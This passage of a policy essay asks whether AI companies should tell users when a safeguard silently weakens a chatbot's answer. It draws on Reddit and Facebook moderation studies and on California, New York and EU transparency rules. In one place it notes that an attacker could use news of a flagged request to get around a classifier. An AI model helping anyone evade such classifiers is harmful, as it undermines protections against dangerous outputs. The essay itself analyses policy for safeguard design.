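One commenter under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* compared the weakened answers to *shadowbanning*, in which a social media platform hides a person's posts from others without telling them. The commenter thought both did little to stop serious opponents and mostly deceived ordinary people. Nobody has run a large experiment comparing silent and explained safeguards in chatbots, but researchers have studied the same choice on social media.

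*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analyzed 32 million posts on Reddit. Volunteers moderate the site's discussion communities and explain only some removals. People who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from automated programs worked about as well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for AI companies because they could never write millions of notices by hand.

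Moderators didn't choose at random which users got an explanation, so some of the difference may reflect the kinds of people or communities involved. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, a companion survey by Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), suggests how explanations might help. More than a third of the 907 Reddit users surveyed didn't understand why moderators had removed their posts. Respondents who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to consider posting again.

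Explaining why a post was removed may also affect other users who see the explanation. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2024) studied two large Reddit communities over 13 months and compared users who had seen explanations of other people's removals with similar users who hadn't. Those who had seen explanations went on to post more. This fits the idea that clear rules reassure honest people and that silent safeguards make many of them reluctant to take part.

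A Facebook study provides stronger evidence of cause and effect, although it concerns the removals rather than the explanations. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) examined 412 million comments that an automated system had scored for rule-breaking. It compared comments that scored just high enough for the system to act with comments that fell just short. Deleting a comment made its author less likely to break the rules later, but hiding comments had small effects that were not statistically significant. The study wasn't designed to compare notified and unnotified users, so it supports visible enforcement only indirectly.

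These results apply best to AI users who want to follow the rules but don't know exactly what they are. A biologist who learns that a classifier flagged a request can rephrase it, appeal or apply for special access. An attacker can use the same information to get around the classifier. On Reddit, evading a rule usually results in an unwanted post that moderators can delete later, but an AI company can't take back a dangerous answer. The moderation studies therefore give good reason to tell users that a safeguard acted and which general subject it covers, but not which words triggered it.

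### What the law requires

Three sets of rules cover most leading AI companies, and all of them concentrate on what a company publishes about its models in general.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report covering its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and summaries of their risk assessments.

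New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's approach closely, but it gives companies less time than California does to report serious incidents.

The European Union's general-purpose AI code of practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act against general-purpose AI companies in August 2026. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks give the EU's AI Office a detailed safety report on each of those models, and publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

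| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public gets | Safety framework and a report on each model | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed |
| Authorities get | Incident reports, usually within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports within 72 hours | The full framework and model reports, and reports of serious incidents |
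| Company may withhold from the public | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Similar details | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

Anthropic has one compliance framework for both the California act and the EU code. Those rules would let it leave a classifier's threshold or attack examples out of its public documents. California requires a company that redacts to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can then at least see that something is missing, and investigators can later check whether the reason was honest.

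None of the three requires a company to tell a user that a safeguard weakened a particular answer. California's rule on disclosing general restrictions might cover the existence of a safeguard like the one in Fable 5, but a paragraph in a long system card would probably satisfy it. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the company manages them. Anthropic's launch post was misleading by omission, but its promise to inform users referred to the three areas it listed. A safeguard meant to slow rival developers also may not count as managing a catastrophic risk under the act.

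The EU's Digital Services Act generally requires a platform that removes a user's post or makes it less visible to tell the user and give reasons, so shadowbanning is usually illegal in the EU. The act makes an exception for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, because spammers would use the notices to improve their spam. A similar rule for AI could require a company to notify the user whenever a safeguard weakens an answer, unless it has strong evidence that the account is being used to attack it. The company would have to record that evidence and show it to a regulator on request, because otherwise it could apply the exception to anyone.
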